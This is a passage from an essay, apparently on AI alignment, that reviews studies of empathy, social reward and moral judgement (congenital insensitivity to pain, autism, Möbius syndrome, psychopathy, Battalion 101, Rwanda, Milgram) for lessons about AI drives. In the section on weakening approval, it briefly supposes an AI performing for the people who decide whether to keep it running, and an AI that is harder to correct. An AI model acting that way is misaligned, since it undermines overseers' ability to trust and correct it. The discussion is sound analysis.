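| Rate filmed accidents in which nobody visibly or audibly shows pain | Lower and more varied ratings, with less distress |

The films showed mishaps such as a skateboarder landing on his back. Most viewers know roughly how that would feel, but the patients had to work it out. The patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also gave higher pain ratings, but the comparison group showed no such link. A strong general response to other people's feelings may therefore make up for never having felt pain, but not everyone responds that strongly. In Macmillan's book extract *The Stuff of Superheroes*, Paul, who has never felt pain, says, "I have a hard time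 showing empathy to someone who is in pain."

*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later study in which Danziger scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and pained faces. The insula and the mid-cingulate cortex became active in both groups. Scientists had associated these regions with pain, but the patients had never felt pain, so they can't have been replaying it. Danziger's team suggested that the regions respond to the unpleasant emotional meaning of the scene, and the patients may have drawn on their experience of grief or exclusion. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores also had more activity in regions used for taking another person's perspective.

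The scans may not show that the patients felt for the victim. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions a proposal that the insula and cingulate respond to anything important. If so, the activity would show only that the patients noticed the injury.

The questionnaire is better evidence on that point, since the patients' empathy scores were no lower than other people's. This matters for symbol grounding. If the circuit behind Sympathy Reward could learn to recognise suffering in others only by comparing it with one's own pain, people who had never felt pain should have little sympathy for it. They seem to learn to recognise it in some other way. An AI without pain might do so too, but it might also underestimate the pain of someone who doesn't complain.

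### A woman who has never felt touch

*Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case. Kim is a 45-year-old American who has never felt touch, temperature or pain on her skin. She also has almost no sense of taste. Most newborns enjoy sugar, but when the researchers put the weakest of their sweet strips on Kim's tongue, she grimaced and asked for water.

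Many psychologists have thought that a baby needs to feel its caregiver's touch to form a secure attachment, and experiments on monkeys seemed to support them. Infant monkeys kept from physical contact developed repetitive movements and explored and played less, even when they could see and hear other monkeys. Kim could also see and hear her family but not feel them, yet psychologists found that her social skills were normal for her age. She was reading by age three and later earned a law degree. She still has friends from high school, and she talks about love, anger and making up after arguments.

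Kim does have raised scores for anxiety, aggression and the need for approval. Mason and colleagues think much of the anxiety is realistic, because she wouldn't feel a burst appendix. They suggest that the aggression may partly come from her frustration with strangers who assume she is unintelligent. None of the tests measured her moral values. Her case shows that a child can have an ordinary emotional life without feeling touch, but not that most children would. Her parents were also unusually devoted, and fought for her care despite doctors' grim predictions.

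Kim seems to have learned from language much of what other people learn through touch. *Can You Describe a Sensation Without Feeling It First?* (Wood, 2023) reports that she did at least as well as 39 strangers and 24 of her friends and relatives on an 80-question test of expressions such as "drove a hard bargain". But she once assumed that grits, the food, must be gritty, until her mother corrected her. She said her definitions of such words "come strictly from what other people have told me". Beren Millidge thinks people learn concepts like loyalty and fairness in much the same way.

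### Faces that cannot move

People with Möbius syndrome are born with a partly or completely paralysed face. Some theorists hold that people must covertly imitate an expression to recognise it quickly and accurately, which would put people with the syndrome at a disadvantage. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020) reports five difficult tests given to 11 people with the syndrome. In one, an expression appeared for only 150 milliseconds. In others, participants saw only the eyes, or had to tell a real smile from a forced one.

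Two of the 11 could barely move their faces, yet they did about as well on every test as a comparison group of 25 highly educated young adults and tended to make the same mistakes. The other nine fell short on at least one test, but seven of them did equally badly or worse at recognising whose face they saw or what emotion a voice expressed, which shouldn't require facial imitation. Möbius syndrome often affects vision too, and Vannuscorps and colleagues think this explains at least part of the difficulty. *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* fits that explanation. Five of its six participants had trouble with expressions, and the same five had trouble with faces in general or with basic vision.

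Recognising a feeling is different from responding to it. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* compared 13 nine-year-olds with the syndrome to 16 without it, measuring facial temperature and a heart rhythm linked to emotional arousal as they watched changing facial expressions. Those with the syndrome had weaker bodily responses and were slightly worse at naming the emotions. Sympathy Reward requires a response, so for an AI, a weak response might matter more than errors in naming emotions. But the study measured arousal, and a child whose skin temperature hardly changes may still want to help.

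An unusual body also changes how other people treat the person who has it. *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport in Interactions* describes a comparison of 37 Americans with Möbius syndrome and 37 without it. The groups didn't differ in depression or anxiety, but the people with the syndrome had lower social competence. Conversation is harder when your face doesn't show the other person that you are interested or amused. Some of the apparent effects of an unusual body may therefore come from how other people respond to it.

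### Blindness and other people's minds

Blind children can't see the frowns, glances and gestures that help other children understand what people are thinking. Psychologists call the ability to work out what someone believes, wants or feels *theory of mind*, and often test it with *false-belief tasks*. In one version that doesn't need sight, a child hears a familiar song with a surprising new ending. The experimenter then asks what a friend who isn't there would expect to hear. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside what she now knows.

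In a study by Brambring and Asbrock, sighted children reliably passed tasks like this at about 5.1 years and blind children at about 6.7. *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children* (Richardson, Saxe and Bedny, 2023) describes that study and compares 17 blind children and teenagers with 114 sighted ones. The blind participants were slightly worse at explaining why characters in stories acted as they did. The brain regions that respond to such stories showed the same pattern in both groups, but it was weaker in the blind group. Some questions concerned blame and lying, but the researchers scored answers as correct or incorrect, so the study measured understanding rather than values.

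By adulthood the difference seems to disappear. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, found that adults born blind use the typical brain network to think about other minds, even when they think about what somebody has seen. MIT News reported at the time that this network could be genetically programmed or could depend on experience other than sight, such as language.

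Later work gives some support to the idea that language matters. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested 116 children aged 7 to 10. The totally blind children scored lower than the sighted children on false-belief tasks, and the size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. An earlier study, *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment*, found no delay on suitable verbal tasks, though many of its participants were old enough to have caught up.

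### Deafness and late language

Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn a language at the usual age. Those whose parents don't know a sign language may not learn one for years, although they can see everybody around them. These children are late to understand that people can hold false beliefs, even on tasks that need few or no words. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences like "she thinks the biscuits are in the tin" both predict how well they do.

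Deaf children at special boarding schools in Nicaragua invented a new sign language in recent decades. Its early form had few signs for thinking and knowing. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) followed adult and adolescent signers for two years. Adults who had learned the early form as children failed a false-belief task that needed few words. Signers whose language developed during the study also got better at understanding false beliefs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) studied deaf adults who had never learned a conventional language and used gestures of their own. They didn't understand false beliefs either, despite a lifetime of watching other people.

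These adults had working eyes, faces and skin, and had lived among people all their lives. Lacking a full language limited this ability in them more than blindness limits it in blind adults. The evidence on early signing is less clear. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on advanced tasks. A small group who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. The review questions that result because the study kept participants who had failed the control questions.

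Understanding false beliefs affects at least one kind of moral judgement. To excuse a man who poisons a well by accident, you have to understand that he thought he was pouring in something harmless. Somebody who couldn't do that might blame him as much as they would blame a murderer. The Nicaraguan studies didn't test this kind of judgement. A person could also fail a false-belief task and still be kind, since toddlers help other people well before they pass such tasks.

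### Paralysis and missing limbs

Spinal injuries cut off sensation from part of the body, but usually in people who have had that sensation for years. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 people with paralysed legs to 15 without injuries. The injured group averaged 55 on an empathy questionnaire, and the uninjured group averaged 68. The injured group also took longer to classify a picture of a needle touching someone's hand as painful (942 milliseconds, compared with 790).

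All 15 injured participants had chronic pain, so the missing sensation may not explain the result. Those who found their long-term pain most unpleasant reported the least concern for others, perhaps because constant pain left them with less attention for other people. Galli and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which people with spinal injuries differed from others on the same questionnaire only by scoring higher on taking another person's point of view.

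People born without a limb have never had sensation from it. Yet according to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, seeing someone else injure that limb still activates their anterior insula, a region linked to emotional empathy. They seem to understand the pain more by inference than by feeling something like it themselves, much like people who have never felt pain.

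### Does disgust make people harsher?

Some psychologists think the body affects moral judgement more directly. They argue that feeling disgusted makes people condemn wrongdoing more severely, even when the disgust comes from something irrelevant, such as a bad smell. If they were right, an AI that couldn't feel disgust would lack something that shapes human moral judgement.

In a related study from 2008, Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported that people who washed their hands after a disgusting film clip were more lenient about wrongs such as lying on a résumé. Another team repeated the study and found no effect. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* objects that the repeat had less room to show a difference, because 41% of its answers were at the top of the scale, "extremely wrong", compared with 28% in the original.

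That objection applies to one replication, but the wider evidence is weak too. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* cites an analysis that pooled many experiments on irrelevant disgust. The overall effect was small, and it was indistinguishable from zero after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

When disgust does seem to affect moral judgment, the effect may not be specific to disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and those with a hand in ice water judged most harshly. In a second experiment, however, the vomit led to harsher punishments for offences against purity than for other offences. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes a continuing dispute over whether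 disgust has a special connection to such offences. People can also be disgusted by things they morally approve of. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* gives the example of a nurse changing an elderly patient's soiled sheets. When that study separated immorality from exposure to germs, most of the link between immorality and disgust disappeared.

These experiments changed how adults felt for only a few minutes, after their values had formed, so they don't rule out that people learn what to condemn partly from years of feeling disgust in childhood. A better test would compare ordinary adults with people who have never been able to feel disgust.

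### Losing one source of information or all of them

People who lack one sense or bodily ability can usually get the same information in other ways. Suppose a girl can tell that her brother is hurt from his face, his voice, what he says, or her memory of similar injuries, and that each cue would alert her 60% of the time, independently of the others. If she has k of these four cues, the chance that she notices is 1 − 0.4ᵏ.

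| Sources she has | Chance that she notices |
|---|---|
| 4 | 97% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0 | 0% |

Losing any one source lowers her chance of noticing by about 4 percentage points, a difference that a study of a dozen people would probably miss. Researchers who tested the sources one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered, yet if she lost all four she would never notice. The results for filmed accidents in Danziger's first study are consistent with this. The patients did clearly worse only on that task, in which they had no memory of pain to draw on and the films left out the victims' expressions and cries.

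A few people manage without two major senses. Mason and colleagues mention Haben Girma, a deafblind author who functions well socially and emotionally, but she can still feel another person's hand. Even Kim, who has lost more kinds of bodily sensation than anyone else in these studies, can see, hear and balance, has a gag reflex, and occasionally feels sensations from inside her body. Mason told UChicago Medicine that "we're not brains in vats" and that Kim had found her own way to form a sense of her body (*Evidence shows how the human brain may tap into visual cues*).

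The people around a child can also make up for what her body lacks. If a baby can't feel her mother's touch, her mother can still feel the baby's touch, and Mason and colleagues think this helps the mother bond with her child. They also report that among children whose only disability is blindness or deafness, the leading risk factor for emotional and behavioural problems is their parents' negative feelings about the disability.

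All these people also had a heartbeat, hormones and a need for food and sleep, whether or not they could feel them clearly. Signals from the body may influence the reward function directly, without the person being aware of them. No human has grown up without these signals, so these studies can't show what human drives would teach a learner with no body. Engineers might be able to give an AI substitutes for the signals.

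## What happens to values when social reward differs?

People with unusual bodies mostly seem to have ordinary drives, but some other people may get unusually little or unusually much reward from company, praise or someone else's relief. This second group is more like an AI whose engineers copied a social drive too weakly or too strongly. Most of the relevant research concerns autism, a developmental condition that affects how people communicate, relate to others and pursue their interests. Autistic people have moral values, and researchers have compared those values with other people's in some detail. Whether autistic people differ in social reward is disputed.

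### The social motivation theory

*The Social Motivation Theory of Autism* (Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues, 2012) describes autism as an extreme case of low social motivation. Social motivation here means paying attention to people, enjoying their company and working to keep their goodwill. Most babies find faces and voices compelling, so they get years of practice with people. On this theory, an autistic baby finds faces and voices less compelling, gets less practice, and later has more trouble working out what others think. An older theory holds that the trouble understanding other minds comes first, and that autistic children then lose interest in social life because it confuses them.

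Chevallier and colleagues cite evidence that autistic children respond less to praise, and that half of autistic adults report having no particular friends. But autistic children are about as attached to their parents as other children are, and autistic adults want romantic partners. Their theory therefore concerns only the wish for friendly contact and acceptance. If this theory is correct, social reward has several parts that can vary separately, and an engineer would have to get each of them right.

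Brain imaging gives the theory only weak support. Some studies found that when autistic people saw faces or received approval, activity was unusual in the amygdala, striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, which help process reward. But Chevallier and colleagues acknowledge that few studies had compared social rewards with other rewards, and that the results were inconsistent. *Impaired Learning of Social Compared to Monetary Rewards in Autism* treats it as a key question whether the difference is specific to social rewards or extends to learning from rewards in general.

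### Wanting company and showing it differently

The psychologists Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar challenged the theory in 2019. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* summarises their objections. Many autistic people say that they want friends and relationships. Behaviour that looks like a lack of interest can have other causes. For example, a girl who looks away while a classmate talks may be concentrating on his words. Social motivation also depends on other people, who respond to what they think a person's behaviour means, and that person then responds to them.

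Damian Milton makes a similar point with his "double empathy problem." As *What Is Social about Autism?* explains it, autistic people have trouble understanding others, but non-autistic people also understand autistic people less well. *Assessment of Social Connection among Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults* adds that many autistic people may badly want to connect with others but face rejection.

The earlier example of two communities shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose approval gives Ana a reward of 1, but her classmates misread her and approve of her sharing only 20% of the time, so she learns to expect a reward of 0.2 from sharing. Approval gives Beth a reward of only 0.22, but her classmates approve 90% of the time, so she also learns to expect about 0.2. An observer would see two girls who care equally little about sharing, although only Beth has an unusual reward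 function.

Researchers could try to separate the two by following children from infancy, and *Development of the Stanford Social Dimensions Scale* says such studies are still needed to establish what causes what. Researchers have also used the hormone oxytocin to try to make social contact more rewarding, but several studies found no effect or a negative one. Chevallier and colleagues mention "quasi-autistic" symptoms among children from Romanian institutions, so upbringing can also produce something that looks like autism. The studies of moral values below may therefore involve a difference in reward, in understanding, in how other people treated the participants, or in all of these.

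### Harm and convention

A three-year-old will usually say that wearing pyjamas to school is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Psychologists call this the distinction between moral and conventional rules. If children learned it by imagining themselves in the victim's place, we might expect autistic children not to make the distinction.

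Blair (1996), in *Brief report*, tested two groups of autistic children, one that could pass false-belief tasks and one that couldn't. Both groups still distinguished hurting people from breaking social conventions. Blair suggested that autistic children react normally to signs of distress, and that this is enough to teach them that hurting people is a different kind of wrong.

But the children might only have been reacting to the crying. *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies* (Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia, 2006) tested this with stories in which a child cries without good reason over something another person did. Neither autistic children nor typical preschoolers condemned the person who had set off the crying. In a separate experiment, 19 autistic children judged a girl who hit a classmate over a toy bear, or one who shared her sweets. They gave blame and praise much as 45 preschoolers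 did, although only one of the 19 had passed both false-belief tasks. The autistic children were much older, with an average age of 12, so the comparison doesn't show that they learned these values at the usual age.

*Moral and social reasoning in autism spectrum disorders* also found the distinction in both groups, each of 18 people, though it was less pronounced in the autistic group. In explaining their judgements, autistic participants gave fewer abstract rules and more general condemnations. In their 2016 review, *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, Margoni and Surian accept that basic moral judgement seems intact, but suggest that autistic children may reach it by relying heavily on an action's consequences. Pulling hair hurts and wearing pyjamas doesn't, so consequences would be enough to tell them apart. But in the stories about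 unjustified crying, the children didn't blame someone merely because another child ended up in tears, which counts against the simplest version of this idea.

### Blame for accidents

Autistic and non-autistic adults differ more clearly in how they judge accidents. In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) gave 24 stories to 13 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults, who rated each action from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). In each story, a character either meant to cause harm or didn't, and somebody either died or was unhurt.

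Autistic and non-autistic participants agreed about deliberate killings, failed attempts to kill and harmless acts, but autistic participants judged accidents more harshly. Non-autistic participants thought a failed attempt to kill was clearly worse than a fatal accident, while autistic participants didn't reliably rate the two differently. The autistic participants had done as well as others on a simple test of false beliefs, so they could probably follow what the characters believed but gave it less weight.

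There is no correct answer to how much an innocent mistake should excuse someone. In the study of ten societies, the Himba and the people of Yasawa also gave little weight to intention, so the autistic participants' judgements are well within the range of human moralities. These participants had an average IQ of 120, while many autistic people have an intellectual disability, so the result may not hold for autistic people in general.

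### Giving in front of an observer

Steven Byrnes's Approval Reward should make people behave better when somebody they want to impress is watching. *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism* (Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2011) tested for this effect in charitable giving. According to The Transmitter's *Peer pressure*, the researchers gave $45 each to 10 autistic and 11 non-autistic adults, who accepted or refused 50 requests to donate to the United Nations Children's Fund. Some requests were good value, such as paying $4 so that the charity would get $16, and others were poor value. The researchers carried out only one request, chosen at random.

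Participants made these choices once alone and once with an observer, whose presence the researchers told them was due to a computer error. Non-autistic participants accepted more requests when watched, and those who gave least when alone changed the most. Autistic participants gave slightly less overall, and being watched didn't make them give more. Both groups responded faster on an attention test when somebody was watching, so the autistic participants hadn't ignored the observer.

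*Reputation management* (2013) repeated the charity result with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults, but also had some of them give money to the observer, who they knew could later give money to them. Both groups then gave more when watched, although the autistic group's increase was smaller. At least some autistic adults can evidently consider how they look to someone else when they have a reason to. This makes it hard to believe what Ralph Adolphs, who led the earlier research, told Caltech: that thinking about what others think of us seemed "completely lacking" in autistic people. Autistic people may value approval less for its own sake, or they may expect less in return from other people.

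According to *Audience effects*, about 30% of autistic people have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people respond more strongly to an audience. Being watched doesn't reliably change how people in general behave. In *Green when seen?*, which wasn't about autism, participants gave an environmental group an average of €0.51 when someone could see their choices and €0.52 when nobody could. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, typical children gave no more when watched, while autistic children gave less.

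### Refusing money from a bad cause

In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Hu, Pereira and colleagues studied 20 autistic and 28 non-autistic Brazilians aged 14 to 25. In half the trials, participants could give up some of their own money so that a children's charity would receive a donation. In the other half, they could earn between 1 and 8 reais, but accepting also sent money to an organisation that killed street animals. Both groups liked the charity and strongly disliked the other organisation. An observer watched some of the choices.

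The autistic participants were as willing as the non-autistic participants to pay for the charity, and more likely to refuse money that also helped the bad cause. The difference was clearest in private, where their odds of refusing were an estimated 64 times as high. That estimate is very imprecise because there were so few participants, and the reported error is compatible with anything from about 3 times to more than 1,000. Non-autistic participants made the moral choice slightly more often when watched, while the autistic participants' choices didn't detectably change.

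Hu and colleagues fitted a model to the choices. For a private offer that pays the participant s and the organisation c, the value of accepting is

V = αs + βc,

where α and β are the weights the participant gives to the two sums. When the money helped the bad cause, α averaged 0.90 among non-autistic participants, so a bigger payment made an offer slightly more attractive. Among autistic participants α averaged −9.27, meaning that a bigger payment made it less attractive. They seem to have treated the money itself as tainted. Hu and colleagues call this inflexible rule-following, though many people would call it integrity.

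Evidence on generosity is mixed. In *Reduced social preferences in autism* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2012), 16 autistic adults donated less than others did across 50 charities, especially to those that help people, but gave considerably more to some charities concerned with mental health and autism. In another small study, described in PsyPost's *Autistic individuals are more prosocial towards strangers and people they barely know*, autistic adults were more generous than others towards strangers. An AI with an unusual social drive might likewise be as generous as a person overall, but towards different recipients.

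### Loyalty, authority and envy

The largest of these comparisons covers a wider range of moral concerns, but it uses only questionnaires. In *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) asked people how much considerations such as harm, unfairness and disloyalty mattered when judging whether something was wrong. Participants also imagined the successes and misfortunes of someone much like them but more successful, and rated their envy and schadenfreude (pleasure at another's misfortune).

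| Autistic participants' ratings | In person (18 autistic, 44 non-autistic) | Online (205 autistic, 238 non-autistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Fairness | No clear difference | Slightly higher |
| Loyalty | No clear difference | Slightly lower |
| Authority | Lower | Slightly lower |
| Purity | Lower | Slightly lower |
| Envy | No clear difference | Lower |
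| Schadenfreude | Lower | No clear difference |

These results are adjusted for age, gender and political views. The differences in values between the online groups were small, at most about a third of a point on a six-point scale. Some people in the online autistic group identified as autistic without a diagnosis. Loustau and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which autistic and non-autistic children gave similar answers in all these areas of morality.

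The adult pattern is roughly what one would expect if approval mattered less to autistic people, since loyalty and respect for authority depend more on a particular group than concern about harm does. But Loustau and colleagues suggest two other explanations, neither of which requires a difference in reward. Autistic people may pay less attention to who belongs to which group, or they may dislike the ambiguity of rules that can be broken without a clear victim.

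Similar average judgements can also hide opposite tendencies. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, asked autistic adults about dilemmas in which harming one person would save others. Their answers were typical on average, but those with stronger autistic traits were less willing to do the harm, apparently because it distressed them. Those with stronger alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own emotions) were more willing, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim. Developers who checked only an AI's final judgements might similarly miss two errors in its drives that cancelled each other out, and those errors might stop cancelling in a new situation.

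### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, tend to be unusually sociable and to approach strangers without fear. Andreia Santos and colleagues (2010) tested whether this affects stereotypes. They showed white children pictures of light-skinned and dark-skinned people and asked which one had done something good or bad. Typical children tended to favour the light-skinned people. The 20 children with Williams syndrome showed no such bias, although they held the usual stereotypes about boys and girls.

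The researchers concluded that racial stereotypes may depend partly on social fear, but that gender stereotypes don't. If so, an AI without that fear might more easily include strangers in its moral circle. But this was one small study of children who also had learning difficulties, and it measured what they assumed about people rather than how they treated them. It is also unclear whether people with Williams syndrome find company more rewarding or just find strangers less frightening. Some of the children from the Bucharest institutions were over-friendly too, probably because of their upbringing.

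### When other people's distress matters less

Psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of guilt, may show what happens when Sympathy Reward is weak. Blair also gave the test of moral and conventional rules to a small group of psychopaths. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that, unlike autistic children, they often failed to distinguish the two kinds of rule. Surprisingly, they tended to say that breaking even conventional rules was wrong no matter who allowed it. A popular explanation is that psychopaths don't empathise with victims, so they don't see suffering as a distinct reason not to do something. They would then know that pulling hair and wearing pyjamas are both against the rules, but not why a teacher's permission excuses only the pyjamas.

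*Psychopaths and blame* calls this account highly controversial. The participants may also have given strict answers to make a good impression. Under either explanation, their answers would have been poor evidence of how they behaved.

Brain injuries separate moral knowledge from emotional response in another way. Moran and colleagues compare their autistic participants with people who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps connect thoughts to emotions. When these patients judged the same stories, they differed from other people in the opposite direction and were too lenient about failed attempts to kill. They seemed to understand that a character had meant to kill someone, but they didn't react to that intent when nobody died.

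Damage in infancy may have more serious effects. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two young adults who had prefrontal damage from before they were 16 months old, one from a road accident and the other from a tumour. Both grew up in stable families, but as adults they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Their moral reasoning was also immature and mostly about avoiding punishment, whereas people injured as adults can usually still explain the rules they break. This suggests that people need emotional responses to others in order to learn moral values, and not only to act on them. Two cases can't establish that, especially since early brain damage can affect many abilities.

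Byrnes places the prefrontal cortex in the Learning Subsystem, so these two people may have had ordinary innate drives. The injury may have left the reward for other people's welfare intact but kept the brain from connecting it to plans and concepts, which would be a failure of symbol grounding.

### Weakening approval in an AI

An engineer might conclude from the autism research that an AI could get by with less Approval Reward than most people have. Autistic participants still condemned harm, valued fairness and refused tainted money, and being watched made little difference to how they behaved. That consistency would be valuable in an AI, because developers mostly see how a system behaves during testing.

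But weakening the social reward wouldn't make an AI indifferent to observers. The autistic adults in *Reputation management* gave more to an observer who could pay them back, and a capable AI would have practical reasons to impress the people who decide whether to keep it running. Approval is also one of the main ways people correct one another, so an AI that cared less about it might be harder to talk out of a mistake.

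The research also doesn't show what would happen with no Approval Reward at all. Nobody has measured how rewarding the people in these studies find approval, and many of them may find it as rewarding as anyone else does. Chevallier and colleagues note that some autistic people eagerly seek company, and doubt whether their theory applies to all autistic people. Autistic people also grow up with parents who praise, comfort and correct them, and most become attached to those parents in the usual way. Social rewards may have helped them develop concern for others, and an AI's designers would still have to supply those rewards.

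## What conduct do ordinary human drives allow?

Engineers could copy every human social reward correctly and still build an AI that did terrible things. People with no known disorder, who loved their children and wanted their friends to respect them, have taken part in mass murder. Psychopaths also took part, but they are too rare to account for the number of participants. Ordinary drives allow this much harm when people's beliefs, companions and circumstances favour it.

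### A police battalion in Poland

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a unit of about 500 men from Hamburg, most of them too old for the regular army. Nazi Germany sent them to occupied Poland in June 1942. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed what they did from post-war interrogations. He describes them as mostly middle-aged family men from the working and lower middle classes, who had grown up before the Nazis came to power. About a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi Party.

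On 13 July their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of Józefów, send the men fit for work to a labour camp, and shoot everyone else. He had tears in his eyes, and he offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The battalion shot some 1,500 people that day, mostly women, children and the elderly. Once the shooting had begun, other men asked to stop or slipped away. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped, and that the rest continued.

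By November 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced at least 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp.

Browning puts most weight on conformity. A man who stepped forward left an unpleasant job to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Those who refused usually said they were too weak to shoot, not that shooting was wrong, which spared the others any reproach. This looks a lot like the effect of Approval Reward. Trapp's tears suggest that he felt something like sympathy too, but he gave the order anyway.

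### Conformity or belief?

Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and reached a very different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He defended it that year at a symposium published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). He argued that most Germans already believed that Jews were a deadly threat, and that the killers thought they were doing something just and necessary.

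He argues that coercion can't explain the killing, because Germany never seriously punished any German for refusing to kill Jews. Men in at least nine police battalions knew they didn't have to kill. He also doubts that they were reluctant. One member of Battalion 101 recalled that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Other members ordered copies of photographs of the battalion's operations.

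His most striking evidence comes from a forced march of prisoners from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. An aide to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over the three-week march, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women but none of the roughly 600 other women. Obedience can't explain killing against orders. Pressure from other guards might explain the killing, but it wouldn't by itself explain why they killed only Jews.

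Browning accepts that Nazi ideas had influenced the policemen "in a general way" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?*), but he doesn't think those ideas had prepared them to kill. The battalion also included 14 men from Luxembourg, who hadn't grown up in Germany. Browning found no sign that they behaved differently, though there is little evidence about them. In his introduction to the symposium, Michael Berenbaum mentions another objection, from the historians Sybil Milton and Henry Friedlander, that the Nazi state also murdered disabled people and Roma, so hatred of Jews can't fully explain its crimes.

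I don't think the disagreement affects the main point about drives. Goldhagen attributes the hatred to German culture, not to a fixed national character, and he thinks re-education after the war largely removed it. In his view, the killers had ordinary drives but were brought up with a murderous hatred. Browning thinks a milder form of that upbringing was enough for the men to take part once their comrades were shooting.

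### Neighbours in Rwanda

Rwanda had far more killers, and many of them were civilians. In April 1994, after the president was assassinated, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. At least half a million people died in about a hundred days.

Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part in the attacks, or 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54. He interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed, only one of whom said he had attacked alone. He asked how many people had joined their attack and how many localities those people came from. The average was 22 attackers from each of the country's smallest administrative units. Multiplying by the 5,852 units where he thought genocide had occurred gives 128,744. To reach his final estimate, he added soldiers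 and militia, allowed for the groups' changing membership, and reduced the figure for places with few attacks.

Later work gives a similar or somewhat higher number. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, a 2022 study by Hollie Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues, used records from the community courts that tried suspects to estimate that these courts convicted about 230,000 people of violent offences. Omar McDoom, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, has estimated that one in five adult Hutu men took part and, more recently, one in four. Even on the highest of these estimates, three-quarters of adult Hutu men did not commit violence.

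In *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?*, McDoom (2013) mapped the homes of all 3,426 residents of one rural community to find out who took part. A man's odds of taking part were 4% higher for each additional percentage point of convicted attackers among the people living within 100 metres of him, so a share ten points higher corresponded to odds about 1.5 times as high. The link was stronger within households, where the odds were 21% to 25% higher for each percentage point. Having Tutsi neighbours made no difference.

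Heads of households had at least six times other men's odds of taking part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. *Research shows middle-aged men led the violence in 1994 genocide in Rwanda* (2022) gives the participants' median age as 34 and quotes Nyseth Nzitatira as saying that the men "were told they had to protect their families" from Tutsi invaders.

McDoom also found that killers had larger social networks than other people, with more ties to other killers and especially strong ties to relatives and neighbours. According to *Antisocial capital*, his article on these networks, ties to people who stayed out of the violence did not make someone significantly less likely to join in. In *Social networks and close quarters* (2021), he told his university, LSE, that sociable people in Rwanda were more likely to take part, although people usually think of violence as anti-social.

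It's harder to say why company mattered. McDoom favours social influence as the explanation, but people with many contacts also heard sooner about chances to loot and were easier for recruiters to find. His earlier paper, *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (2005), lists coercion, opportunism, habit, conformity, racism and indoctrination among the motives. The maps can't separate these explanations, and they don't show that sociable people are more violent in general.

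### Milgram's experiments

A laboratory experiment can separate some of the causes that act together in a genocide. In 1963 the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram published an experiment in which volunteers thought they were helping to study memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to increase the shock by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The shocks were fake and the other man was an actor. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. Twenty-six of the 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

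Milgram changed the arrangement many times, and reported the results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). Most versions had 40 participants.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
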